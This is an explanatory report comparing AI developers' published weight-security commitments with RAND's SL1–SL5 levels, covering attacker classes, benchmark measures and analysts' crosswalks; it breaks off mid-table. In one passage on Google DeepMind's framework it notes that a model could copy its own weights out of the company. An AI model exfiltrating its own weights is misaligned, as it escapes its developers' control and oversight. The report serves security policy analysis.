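# Comparing AI Developers' Security Standards on the RAND Security Levels

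## What are the RAND security levels, and what does it mean to map a company onto them?

The RAND security levels are a five-step scale, SL1 to SL5, for how well an AI developer protects its model weights against theft. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. The scale comes from the American nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024). Each level corresponds to the strongest class of attacker that the protection is likely to stop.

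Developers mostly describe their security in their own tiers, such as Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard or OpenAI's High standard. Those tiers have no common definitions, so outside analysts have tried to translate them into RAND's levels, a process called a crosswalk. Before assigning a level, an analyst has to settle several questions, most of which stem from how RAND built the scale.

### Why weights matter, and why developers wrote their own tiers

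Leading models are expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training costs and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights and might be deducible from them.

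Theft also removes the developer's control. A company that serves its model over the internet can refuse requests and watch for abuse, but it can do neither when a thief runs a private copy. No one can recall a copy once it is out. RAND counted one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of top models by early 2024, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The scale does not apply to models whose weights the developer publishes on purpose, because there is nothing left to protect.

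Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports a warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI that China-based AI companies are distilling American frontier models, which means training new models on the outputs of existing ones. Distillation doesn't involve taking a model's weights, but it does suggest that well-funded companies want the capabilities those weights contain.

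Protecting a model from a government costs far more than protecting it from a lone hacker, and many models do not justify the expense. Developers therefore wrote frontier safety policies, which state the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the protections they trigger. A capability threshold is the level of capability that calls for stronger protection. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December.

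RAND had some sympathy with companies that set their own security requirements, because a security team knows things about its systems that it cannot responsibly publish. But if a stolen model could hurt the public, the public bears the risk of one team's idiosyncratic view of what counts as secure. RAND also noticed that the early policies often defined their levels by the attacker to be stopped but had no concrete plans for stopping that attacker. RAND meant its own levels to fill that gap and to give companies and policymakers a common vocabulary.

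### Five attackers, five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the report that introduced the scale, starts by sorting attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The classes draw on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists, industry security experts and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. The figures below are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

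| Attacker class | Staff | Time | Budget | Starting position | Level that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
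| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; the insider has access instead | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4 |
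| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 |

The OC classes describe operations, and one organisation can run operations of more than one class. According to Nevo and colleagues, the top cyber powers can each mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest priorities. "Secure against nation-states" could therefore mean SL4 or SL5, and the attacker's budget differs a hundredfold between the two.

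OC3 covers both criminal gangs, which have money and tools, and insiders such as a disgruntled researcher, who already has authorised access. Nevo and colleagues group them because robust defence against either costs about the same, though the defences only partly overlap. SL3 requires defending against both, so a company that keeps gangs out but trusts its own staff completely has not reached it.

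The definition of SL5 also gives a weaker assurance than that of SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations, which come from stronger attackers. RAND attaches no probability to "likely", and the number of attempts matters too. If a defence has a 90 percent chance of stopping any single operation and ten independent operations target the company, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

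### Goals and benchmark measures

Each level has a security goal and a benchmark. The goal defines the level by the attacker the system should stop. The benchmark is a list of concrete measures that RAND offered as an example of how a developer might meet that goal. Much of the trouble with crosswalks comes from treating the goal and the benchmark as interchangeable.

To decide which security measures belong at each level, Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-ins. They and their experts scored each from 1 to 5 for every attacker class. A score of 1 meant up to a 20 percent chance that one operation could succeed, and a score of 5 meant more than 80 percent. They then assigned measures against each attack to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against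 it start at SL3. Planting a spy among job candidates scores 1 for OC1 through OC3 and 3 for OC4, so defences against it start at SL4.

The experts then adjusted the lists over several rounds. RAND described this process as a compromise between conflicting advice, with no strict formula. The scores indicate what each attacker could do to an average technology company with ordinary, SL1-grade security. They do not measure how well a company with the full SL4 benchmark would hold out, so that judgment rests on expert opinion.

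The benchmarks are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3. RAND's lists are long, but a few entries give the flavour:

- **SL3:** Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme is in place, and an elite outside team attacks the system to test it. There are two independent layers of security.
- **SL4:** Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The company vets its investors, and the layers rise to four.
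- **SL5:** Weights sit on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users. Protection matches what the US government requires for Top Secret compartmented information, with eight layers.

The hardware limit works because weights are bulky. RAND put frontier models in the terabytes. Through a link capped at one megabyte per second, a single terabyte takes nearly twelve days to leave the building, which gives the defenders time to notice. (The experts argued about this one. Some thought it an incredibly useful tool, others that it would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.)

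RAND warned that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company might meet a goal by other means, or it might implement nearly all the benchmarks and still have its weights stolen through one forgotten copy on a badly protected server. RAND instead recommended using the benchmarks to judge whether a company consistently falls short of what experts would expect at a given level.

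### How feasible are SL4 and SL5?

RAND's summary has eight urgent recommendations, including insider-threat programmes and fewer people with access to the weights. RAND judged that companies could achieve most of them within about a year if they made them a priority, and added that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented them.

RAND expected SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3, and perhaps changes to how data centres are set up, because developers can no longer trust software safeguards and general-purpose hardware at the critical points. It never called SL4 impossible. One SL4 measure is confidential computing, in which the processor protects the weights even while the model runs. In mid-2024 RAND considered this feasible in the near term but not ready for production, and the benchmark requires it only "when available".

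RAND wrote that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible" because off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Several of the SL5 measures still had to be developed, and RAND expected companies to need help from the national security community. It wrote that the critical measures "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". RAND gave the five years as an example of a long time, though people quote it as a forecast. It also doubted that the work would happen at all unless someone actively pushed for it.

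Judgements about SL4 and SL5 deserve less confidence than those about the lower levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3, but at SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about fundamentals. RAND reports that some experts believed the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker, while others believed no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If a company met the complete SL3 benchmark and nothing more, an expert from the first group who judged it by the security goal would have to place it at SL5, while an expert from the second group would say that no company will ever reach SL5.

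### Has RAND revised the levels?

The security levels have not changed in substance since RAND published them in 2024. A revision in June 2024 added acknowledgements, corrected formatting and made one addition to an appendix. In July 2026 RAND published a follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), on a different asset, the research know-how behind AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* reprints the 2024 attacker classes and security levels with the same staffing and budget figures, and describes itself as building on the older framework "rather than replacing it".

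The 2024 levels are now called weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5, and a parallel set of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, covers know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that could sensibly aim for WSL4 and ISL2 at once. "SL4" alone may therefore be ambiguous in a document from late 2026. Here SL always means the weight levels.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which was not written for RAND, begins to turn SL5 into a standard for AI data centres. Meeting that standard would not be the same as meeting RAND's 2024 benchmark.

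### What an analyst places on the scale, and how

"Company X is at SL3" can mean three things. It can mean that the company's policy commits it to that level of protection, often only for models that cross some future threshold. It can mean that the company claims to have reached that level, as when it announces that it now meets its own standard. Or it can mean that the company's defences would in fact provide that protection if a capable attacker tried to breach them. RAND defined its levels in this third sense, so strictly speaking only working defences have a security level. Assigning a level to a policy assumes that the company carries the policy out and that it works.

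The evidence gets scarcer in the same order. Anyone can read a policy. A company can choose whether to publicly claim it has reached a level, and outsiders usually can't check the details. Even the people who run the defences mostly don't know what those defences would withstand until a serious attack, simulated or real, tests them.

Analysts also have three methods of arriving at a level:

1. **By the attacker named.** The analyst finds the adversary that the developer says it will stop, looks up the matching OC class and reads off the level.
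2. **By the controls listed.** The analyst compares the developer's stated measures with RAND's benchmarks.
3. **By expert judgement.** Someone with security experience weighs whatever is known, public or private, and estimates the level.

Mapping a company's actual defences onto the levels usually relies on expert judgement, because public documents do not settle which level the company meets. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gives a personal estimate after warning that the information is "not publicly stated anywhere". More recently, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3.

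The methods need not agree, even on a single short text. Here is an invented policy from an invented developer:

> Once a model crosses our threshold for dangerous biological capabilities, we will secure its weights against criminal groups and state-sponsored hackers. Two employees must approve any access to the weights. We will run an insider-threat programme and pay an outside team to attack our systems. The head of research may grant exceptions for urgent work.

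The policy is at SL4 if we classify it by the attacker it names. It covers state-sponsored hackers, and RAND puts many of the world's leading state-sponsored groups in OC4.

Judged by its controls, the policy drops to SL3. Approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme and outside attack testing all come from the SL3 benchmark, and nothing in the text comes from the SL4 one. Even SL3 is generous, because the benchmarks are cumulative and the policy omits encryption, software updates and dozens of other items from SL1 and SL2. A strict analyst would therefore not assign it any level.

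An experienced security reviewer would probably look first at the last sentence. Urgent work is common in an AI company, and each exception could leave a copy of the weights outside the controls. Nevo and colleagues estimated that an OC3 attacker would have a 40 to 60 percent chance of exploiting stray, less secure copies at an ordinary technology company, and an OC4 attacker more than 80 percent. The reviewer might therefore say SL2. A colleague who expected the head of research to refuse nearly every request might say SL3, and the text doesn't provide enough information to decide between the two ratings.

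All of these readings concern only the promise. Suppose the developer announces a year later that it has met its standard, and a month after that the hired team obtains the weights through an old backup that nobody had listed. The promise, and the announcement that it has been met, would still map to SL4 based on the attacker named, even though the defences failed against a team that may have had no more than OC3 resources.

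The first method tends to give the highest level, because a developer can easily name a formidable attacker. Matching controls tends to give a lower level, because developers have good reason not to publish the details of their defences, and an analyst cannot credit undisclosed measures.

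## What do the developers' policies say when laid side by side?

Before translating frontier safety policies into RAND levels, an analyst needs to see what each company wrote about its weights side by side. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has compiled these passages since 2024 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first edition covered three policies, and the March and December 2025 editions each covered twelve.

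METR doesn't rank the companies or assign them RAND levels, so the collection is mostly useful as source material for mapping the policies to those levels. It also shows why the mapping is hard, since even the companies that cite RAND, or number their security levels as RAND does, mean different things by the numbers.

### How METR compares the policies

METR quotes the relevant passages from each company's policy under headings for subjects that several policies share, adding page references and very little comment. The August 2024 edition covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under eight headings. One of these was model weight security, and the three companies' excerpts on it fill three pages.

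METR's comparison grew to twelve policies because of a pledge made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, including how they would secure unreleased weights, and four more joined later. METR updated its first edition in November 2024. For the March 2025 edition, it added Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. It mentioned similar documents from IBM and Samsung only in a footnote, so the twelve are METR's selection. It also split the heading on halting development and deployment in two, bringing the total to nine headings.

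The December 2025 edition covers the same companies under the same headings, with newer quotations. METR also added extracts from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53. Signatories of the Code commit to an "adequate level" of cybersecurity. The California law requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. Neither extract specifies how strong an attacker the protection must stop.

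METR has some ties to the policies and the companies that wrote them. It introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, Google DeepMind thanked it for contributing expertise to its first framework, and G42 names it as a collaborator on G42's framework. These ties are less of a concern because METR doesn't grade the policies.

Some of the quotations are also out of date, because several of the policies have changed since the December 2025 edition. METR quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, which the company replaced in April 2026. xAI (2026) put a new framework into effect on 30 June. The edition reliably records what the companies had published by the end of 2025, but readers need a company's own document to know what it promises today.

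### What does "present" mean?

METR opens the 2025 editions with a table of which policies contain each element. The table lists weight security as "present" in eleven of the twelve policies. The exception is the policy from Naver, a South Korean internet company.

"Present" only means that METR found a passage on the subject, so eleven out of twelve is not necessarily close to a consensus. For example, the table doesn't distinguish between NVIDIA's and Anthropic's policies on this subject. NVIDIA promises in one sentence to restrict access to essential personnel at first and to have "rigorous security protocols", while Anthropic lists the attackers it has in mind and four groups of criteria, including independent testing by well-known experts.

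The count also doesn't show which attackers the companies intend to stop. In the passages METR quotes, six of the eleven companies give some indication of the attacker: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, G42, Microsoft and xAI. The passages from OpenAI, Meta, Cohere, Amazon and NVIDIA describe controls or intentions without indicating how capable an attacker they expect. An analyst therefore couldn't use the expected attacker to assess those five.

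The count also leaves out whether the protection exists yet. In the draft policy that METR quoted in March 2025, xAI wrote that it intended to put in place security good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor. By December, xAI wrote that it had done so, but its entry in the table is the same in both editions. OpenAI's entry didn't change either, although the company had replaced a list of steps that better security "might require" with practices that it will require for its more dangerous models.

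The table shows when a policy covers a subject for the first time, but not when an existing passage gets stronger, weaker or more specific. Between March and December 2025, the number of policies covering accountability rose from ten to twelve, and the number covering deployment safeguards rose from eleven to twelve.

A policy can cover weight security without increasing protection as models become more dangerous. METR finds capability thresholds in only nine policies, and it lists Cohere and NVIDIA as covering weight security but not thresholds. Cohere's passage describes general controls, such as multifactor authentication and penetration testing, and tighter restrictions on unreleased weights, but does not tie any of them to a model's capabilities.

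Naver's missing entry is also weak evidence about how well it protects its weights. METR found no passage on weight security in Naver's framework, but a company can protect its weights carefully without mentioning it in a safety policy.

The count will probably become less informative over time. Once a law requires large developers to publish something about securing their weights, such a passage mostly shows that the developer has complied.

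METR sets out its view of what developers should aim for in a sample policy, the *Safety Security Framework*, which includes security that meets at least RAND's SL3 goals. *Common Elements* does not measure the twelve companies against that level, and the text it quotes for five of them would not be enough to do so.

### Google DeepMind's first scale

In METR's excerpts on weight security, only Google DeepMind and Magic mention RAND by name. Google DeepMind goes much further than Magic, attaching a RAND level to each of its main capability thresholds, though it did not do this at first.

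The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, had a security scale of its own, numbered 0 to 4. The company gave rough RAND equivalents for the top four levels:

| Google DeepMind's level, May 2024 | Main protection | Company's rough RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard industry controls, such as multifactor authentication | None given |
| 1 | Limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models | 3 |
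| 2 | Nobody outside the core research team can reach raw weights alone, except for a business need | 3 to 4 |
| 3 | Staff reach the weights only from hardened, closely logged workstations | 4 |
| 4 | People generally cannot reach the weights at all, and special hardware protects them in use | 5 |

METR's August 2024 edition quoted the descriptions of all five levels but left out the RAND equivalents, which appear right beside them in the original and are needed for a crosswalk. A reader of that edition who assumed that the two sets of numbers matched would have placed level 1 two RAND levels too low.

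Google DeepMind's stated RAND equivalents look generous. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes an insider-threat programme and an elite outside team that attacks the system, and Google DeepMind lists neither at its level 1. However, the company relied on an earlier RAND working paper, because RAND's full report came out about two weeks after the company's policy.

The first version also left out which capabilities called for which level. Google DeepMind put that off to future work.

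Google DeepMind replaced its own security scale with RAND's numbers in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in February 2025. Level 2 now meant protection "generally aligned" with RAND SL2, whereas nine months earlier it had meant roughly SL3 to SL4. The first version hadn't assigned levels to any capability, so this change doesn't show that Google DeepMind lowered its standards. But a reader who compared the two versions by number alone would miss that the meaning of level 2 had dropped by one or two RAND levels.

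Version 2.0 also contains an important qualification, that Google DeepMind was referring to RAND's principles and not to the benchmark measures. The company repeated this in versions 3.0 and 3.1. A reader who starts with version 3.1 might mistake it for a recent retreat.

The qualification is reasonable, and Google DeepMind supports it by quoting RAND's own warning about the benchmarks. But it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether Google has met SL3. If an analyst discovers that Google lacks a control on RAND's SL3 list, the company can answer that it never adopted the list and meets the goal by other means. To show that Google had missed SL3, the analyst would have to show that a criminal syndicate or an insider could probably steal the weights, which is much harder than checking for a missing control.

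### Which capabilities call for which level?

METR's December 2025 edition reproduces the recommendations from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025. The table below compares them with those in version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026 and still listed as the newest version on the company's *Frontier Safety* page in July. The table gives the reasons in shortened form.

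| What the model can do | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Google DeepMind's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2 | 2+ | Theft could be very damaging, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be OC3-grade thieves |
| Give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2 | 2+ | States might want the model, but better automated defence could limit the harm, and more security would slow innovation |
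| Manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale | 2 | 2+ | Harm comes more slowly and society can defend itself |
| Substantially speed up AI research | 3 | 3 | A thief could use it to build stronger models, though the weights are worth less without the systems around them |
| Fully automate the work of AI research teams at Google | 4 | 4 | A thief could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities |

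(The company attaches a condition to level 4, that the whole frontier AI field has to take it on.)

These levels reflect a tradeoff between the benefits and drawbacks of security, not a forecast of who will try to steal the model. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind accepted in version 3.0 that well-resourced states might be interested, but still recommended SL2, which is designed to stop one opportunistic professional. It judged that the benefits of stronger security did not justify the harm to innovation.

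The reasoning for weapons is weaker. Google DeepMind argues that the people a stolen model would help most are not very capable thieves. That is probably true, but they could get the weights from someone else. A criminal syndicate could steal and sell them, or a disgruntled employee could post them online, and a low-resourced actor would then only need to download a copy. Google DeepMind mentions the danger of a leak in the sentence before it makes this argument.

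For AI research, Google DeepMind uses RAND's framework as the most useful reference available, while acknowledging that RAND did not design it for this case. RAND's attacker classes describe human operations, but part of the concern here is that a model could copy its own weights out of the company.

All of the levels are recommendations to the frontier AI field for the minimum security that developers should apply. Google DeepMind adds that its own security may commonly exceed them, but does not state what level it has reached. The table therefore shows what the company thinks would be appropriate at each threshold, not how well Google protects Gemini, its main family of models.

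The recommendations are also looser than they appear in the table. Under version 3.1, a model that has crossed one of these thresholds can pass the security test if its weights have the recommended level of protection, if Google DeepMind judges the protection adequate on other grounds (for instance, because it matches what similar models receive), or if the company decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

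The comparison with similar models is the most troubling of these alternatives. If every developer of a model able to assist cyberattacks protected it at SL1, each could point to the others and call its own security adequate, and none would ever need to reach SL2. Google DeepMind defends this flexibility by arguing that extra security achieves little if an equally capable model is easy to steal elsewhere. That's a fair point about marginal risk, but the flexibility makes it hard to treat the number in the table as a commitment.

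Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. Google DeepMind doesn't assign these a numbered security level, so a comparison based only on the table will miss them.

### Where does "2+" belong?

The main security change in version 3.1 is the new level 2+, which replaced level 2 for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google DeepMind defines it as RAND SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state.

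That is almost exactly RAND's description of OC3, the criminal syndicates and insiders that SL3 is supposed to stop. 2+ therefore belongs at SL3 if judged by the attacker it names. But Google DeepMind has a separate level 3, which it aligns with SL3 and recommends only for models that speed up AI research. If 2+ dealt fully with syndicates and insiders, it is not obvious which additional attackers level 3 would stop.

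Google DeepMind's lists of possible measures help a little in comparing its levels with RAND's. At level 2+, the company suggests dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks for people with sensitive access, a round-the-clock response team and exercises in which testers imitate well-resourced attackers. RAND's SL3 list also includes an insider-threat programme and advanced attack testing. At level 3, Google DeepMind adds measures to stop any one person reaching the weights alone, to harden infrastructure and to prevent data from leaving. RAND also puts approval by more than one person at SL3.

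Judged by its controls, 2+ is a partial SL3 that leaves out some important measures. Google DeepMind may intend this, since it writes that the extra measures should "address risks" from insiders and well-resourced groups, a weaker aim than being likely to thwart them. Oddly, although the company disclaims RAND's benchmarks, the level it has created makes sense mainly as a list of measures.

Testers at 2+ should imitate attackers that include "advanced persistent threat" groups, a term security professionals mostly use for state-backed hackers. But Google DeepMind describes the extra protection as aimed at non-state attackers, and testing against a state-backed group is not a promise to stop one. An analyst who searched the text for mentions of states could therefore assign too high a level.

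*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary published on Substack, treats 2+ as a higher requirement than the old level 2 and counts it as an improvement, but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. The requirement did rise on paper, but Google DeepMind barely changed its reasons for the three thresholds. It still justifies protecting weapons-capable models at 2+ by arguing that the likely users are not OC3-grade thieves, which was its argument for stopping at level 2. The company doesn't explain in those passages why it raised the level to 2+.

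The RAND scale has no half-levels, so an analyst has to round. Someone who placed the weapons threshold at SL2 in March 2026 could have moved it to SL3 in May because of the new text, without knowing whether Google had changed any controls. Google's security may already have been above SL2, as the company hinted, in which case the new text only described existing practice.

### Magic cites RAND but adopts no level

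Magic, which develops AI coding models, mentions RAND's report in its AGI Readiness Policy but does not choose a security level from it. In the passage METR quotes, Magic promises to follow RAND's recommendations in strengthening the security of its weights and code and in dividing up internal access so that fewer people can reach them.

Magic expects security measures based on RAND's report to make theft extremely difficult for non-state actors "and eventually state-level actors". The non-state part suggests SL3 and the state-level part suggests SL4 or SL5, but Magic gives no date for the latter and could be years from it without contradicting its policy. Basing measures on RAND's report doesn't narrow the range much, because the report makes recommendations for every level from SL1 to SL5.

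The promise is also conditional. Magic will introduce the measures if it sees evidence that its models are proficient in one of the dangerous areas it tracks, such as cyberattacks or automated AI research. Until then, the passage does not commit it to RAND-based protection. Listing Magic as "SL3, later SL4" in a crosswalk would be a defensible reading of its goal but quite misleading about its current commitments.

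### G42's levels have the same numbers but different meanings

G42, a technology group based in the United Arab Emirates, announced its framework on 6 February 2025 (G42, 2025). The framework has security levels numbered 1 to 4, which from their numbering appear to correspond to RAND's first four. The table below combines the definitions that METR quotes with the examples of measures in G42's own online summary.

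| Level | Whom G42's security should stop | G42's examples of measures | Whom RAND's level of the same number should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody in particular, because the models pose little danger | None, and G42 might publish the weights | An amateur with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Any malicious person or organisation, including state-sponsored ones | Access controls, attack testing and simulated attacks | One professional with up to $10,000 |
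| 3 | Concerted attempts with support from state programmes | Encryption, access that needs several people, and checks on every user and device | A criminal syndicate with up to $1 million, or an insider |
| 4 | Concerted attempts with support from state programmes | "Maximum security measures" | A leading state institution with up to $10 million |

G42's security levels don't match RAND's, starting with level 1, which covers models whose weights G42 might release to everyone. RAND's scale does not apply to published weights, so level 1 has no RAND equivalent. Even SL1, RAND's lowest level, requires enough security to keep amateurs out.

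At level 2, the gap between G42 and RAND is much wider. G42 wants it to be "highly unlikely" that a malicious organisation could obtain the weights, and its first example of such an organisation is a state-sponsored group. RAND's SL2 is meant to protect against a lone professional, and state attackers first appear at OC4, two classes higher.

Read literally, G42's level 2 corresponds to SL4, and arguably SL5, because it covers state-sponsored attackers and sets no upper limit on their resources. Anthropic, by contrast, counted state-sponsored programmes within the scope of its ASL-3 standard only when they use broad, untargeted techniques. A more modest reading of G42's level 2 is possible because RAND classifies operations by their resources, whoever sponsors them. Hackers who work for a small, poor government might manage only an OC3 operation, and SL3 would be enough against them.

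The controls at G42's level 2 suggest a lower RAND level than its description of the attacker does. Access controls and attack testing are sensible, but they fall far short of SL4 measures such as hardware limits on outgoing data. G42's controls look more like SL2, or SL3 if the testing is very good. Encryption, which RAND expects at the lower levels, appears in G42's summary only at level 3. An analyst could therefore rate G42's level 2 as SL2 based on its controls or SL4 based on the attacker it describes, and the text would support either rating.

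G42 defines levels 3 and 4 in almost the same words. Both should resist concerted, state-supported attempts to steal the weights. The definition of level 3 also covers key algorithmic secrets, but that of level 4 doesn't, so on a literal reading the lower level protects more. G42 surely meant level 4 to be stronger, since it calls that level "maximum safeguards", but level 3 already includes the strongest attacker G42 describes. RAND avoids this problem by splitting state operations into OC4 and OC5. G42's "maximum security measures" is also too vague to compare with RAND's list.

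Read literally, G42's commitment at level 2 is stronger than what Google DeepMind recommends for a model that could help people build biological weapons. It would be strange if G42 planned to stop state hackers with access controls and simulated attacks. It seems more likely that G42 drafted the policy loosely, listing the kinds of people who might want the weights without considering what it would take to keep each of them out.

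## How have analysts translated company standards into RAND levels?

METR quotes the policies but doesn't translate them into RAND levels. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, attempted a translation in a 2025 post, *AI companies aren't planning to secure critical model weights*. He read the security plans of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that they amount to "just SL3-4 security for powerful AI", which he considers very inadequate.

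That is one analyst's judgement, based on public documents, and it covers only what the companies plan. Stein-Perlman adds that the companies will probably not follow their current policies.

### Stein-Perlman's reading of each developer

| Developer | Plan | RAND level in the post | Stein-Perlman's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High standard | "SL2 or slightly better" | The themes are reasonable, but OpenAI names no attackers and the wording is too loose to test |
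| OpenAI | Critical standard | None | OpenAI had yet to define it, and the capabilities that trigger it sound very high |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels | SL2 to SL4 | Google DeepMind uses RAND's numbers itself, but gives no details and calls them recommendations |
| Anthropic | ASL-3 Security Standard | None | It leaves out states that target Anthropic, and probably many insiders |
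| Anthropic | ASL-4 Security Standard | None | Anthropic promises to stop state-level attackers but has published no plan for doing so |

The overall figure of SL3 to SL4 applies to "powerful AI" and is not an average of these rows. Stein-Perlman's example is a system as useful to an AI company as making its employees ten times faster. For models that automate AI research, Google DeepMind recommends levels 3 and 4. OpenAI had not specified its top standard, and Anthropic made a stronger promise, which Stein-Perlman did not believe. The range therefore comes mostly from Google DeepMind's numbers. The post gives no separate RAND level for Anthropic, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic in particular plans for SL3 or SL4.

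Stein-Perlman also treated each company differently, which was probably unavoidable because the companies publish different kinds of information. He took Google DeepMind's RAND numbers as written, judged OpenAI by the general themes of its controls, and described Anthropic's standard by the attackers it excludes. As a result, "SL2" means different things for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since OpenAI's rating is an impression of how its controls sound and Google DeepMind's is a goal the company chose.

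Stein-Perlman's treatment of ASL-4 mixes what Anthropic said the standard would achieve with whether Anthropic will achieve it. Anthropic wrote that ASL-4 security would protect weights against theft by state-level adversaries. Read literally, that goal is at least SL4 and arguably SL5. Stein-Perlman acknowledges this exception in a footnote, then sets it aside because Anthropic had not specified the standard. He adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than Nobel laureates by 2027, and that he saw no sign Anthropic would be able to keep states out by then. His doubt is reasonable, but a clearer entry would list the goal as SL4 or SL5 and record the doubt separately.

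All the levels are also conditional. Each company left itself a way to lower its protections if a rival doesn't match them, so even an accurate translation only gives the level the company intends to reach if its competitors adopt comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that another developer had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and it promised to stay more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic wrote that it might reduce its required safeguards, and would then acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

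### Comparisons that assign no levels of their own

Other comparisons of the same companies do much less to translate their standards into RAND levels. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), an explainer for general readers, lists the topics covered by Anthropic's and OpenAI's security, such as access controls and monitoring, and mentions RAND levels only for Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares developers' policies with the European Union's Code of Practice, so it uses the Code's requirement for adequate cybersecurity as its standard rather than RAND's attacker classes.

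| Comparison | Yardstick | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein-Perlman | RAND levels | No number | SL2 or slightly better, for the High standard | SL2 to SL4 |
| *All the labs AI safety plans* | The three policies against each other | No number | No number | SL2 for weapons, SL4 for automated AI research |
| Future of Life Institute | EU Code of Practice | No number | No number | No number |
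| METR | Shared headings | No number | No number | Google DeepMind's own levels, quoted |

The comparisons that give a RAND level for Google DeepMind agree only because they all took it from Google DeepMind, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The level for OpenAI comes only from Stein-Perlman. The table gives no level for Anthropic, which is odd because Anthropic describes the attackers it has in mind in more detail than the other two companies do.

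*All the labs AI safety plans* summarizes Anthropic's standard in a way that could easily lead to a wrong RAND level. It quotes Anthropic's aim of being "highly protected against non-state attackers", and a reader with only that phrase would place ASL-3 at SL3. But the phrase comes from the summary at the front of Anthropic's policy, and the detailed section excludes some non-state attackers, including some of Anthropic's own employees.

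### Which attackers does ASL-3 cover?

The detailed list is in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic requires the ASL-3 Security Standard for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or one that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

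Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

The table below matches each attacker on the 2025 list to the closest RAND operational capacity class. RAND did not make these matches, and some are debatable.

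| Attacker in Anthropic's policy | In scope? | Closest RAND class | Reason for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists | Yes | OC1 to OC3 | They range from hobbyists to capable groups |
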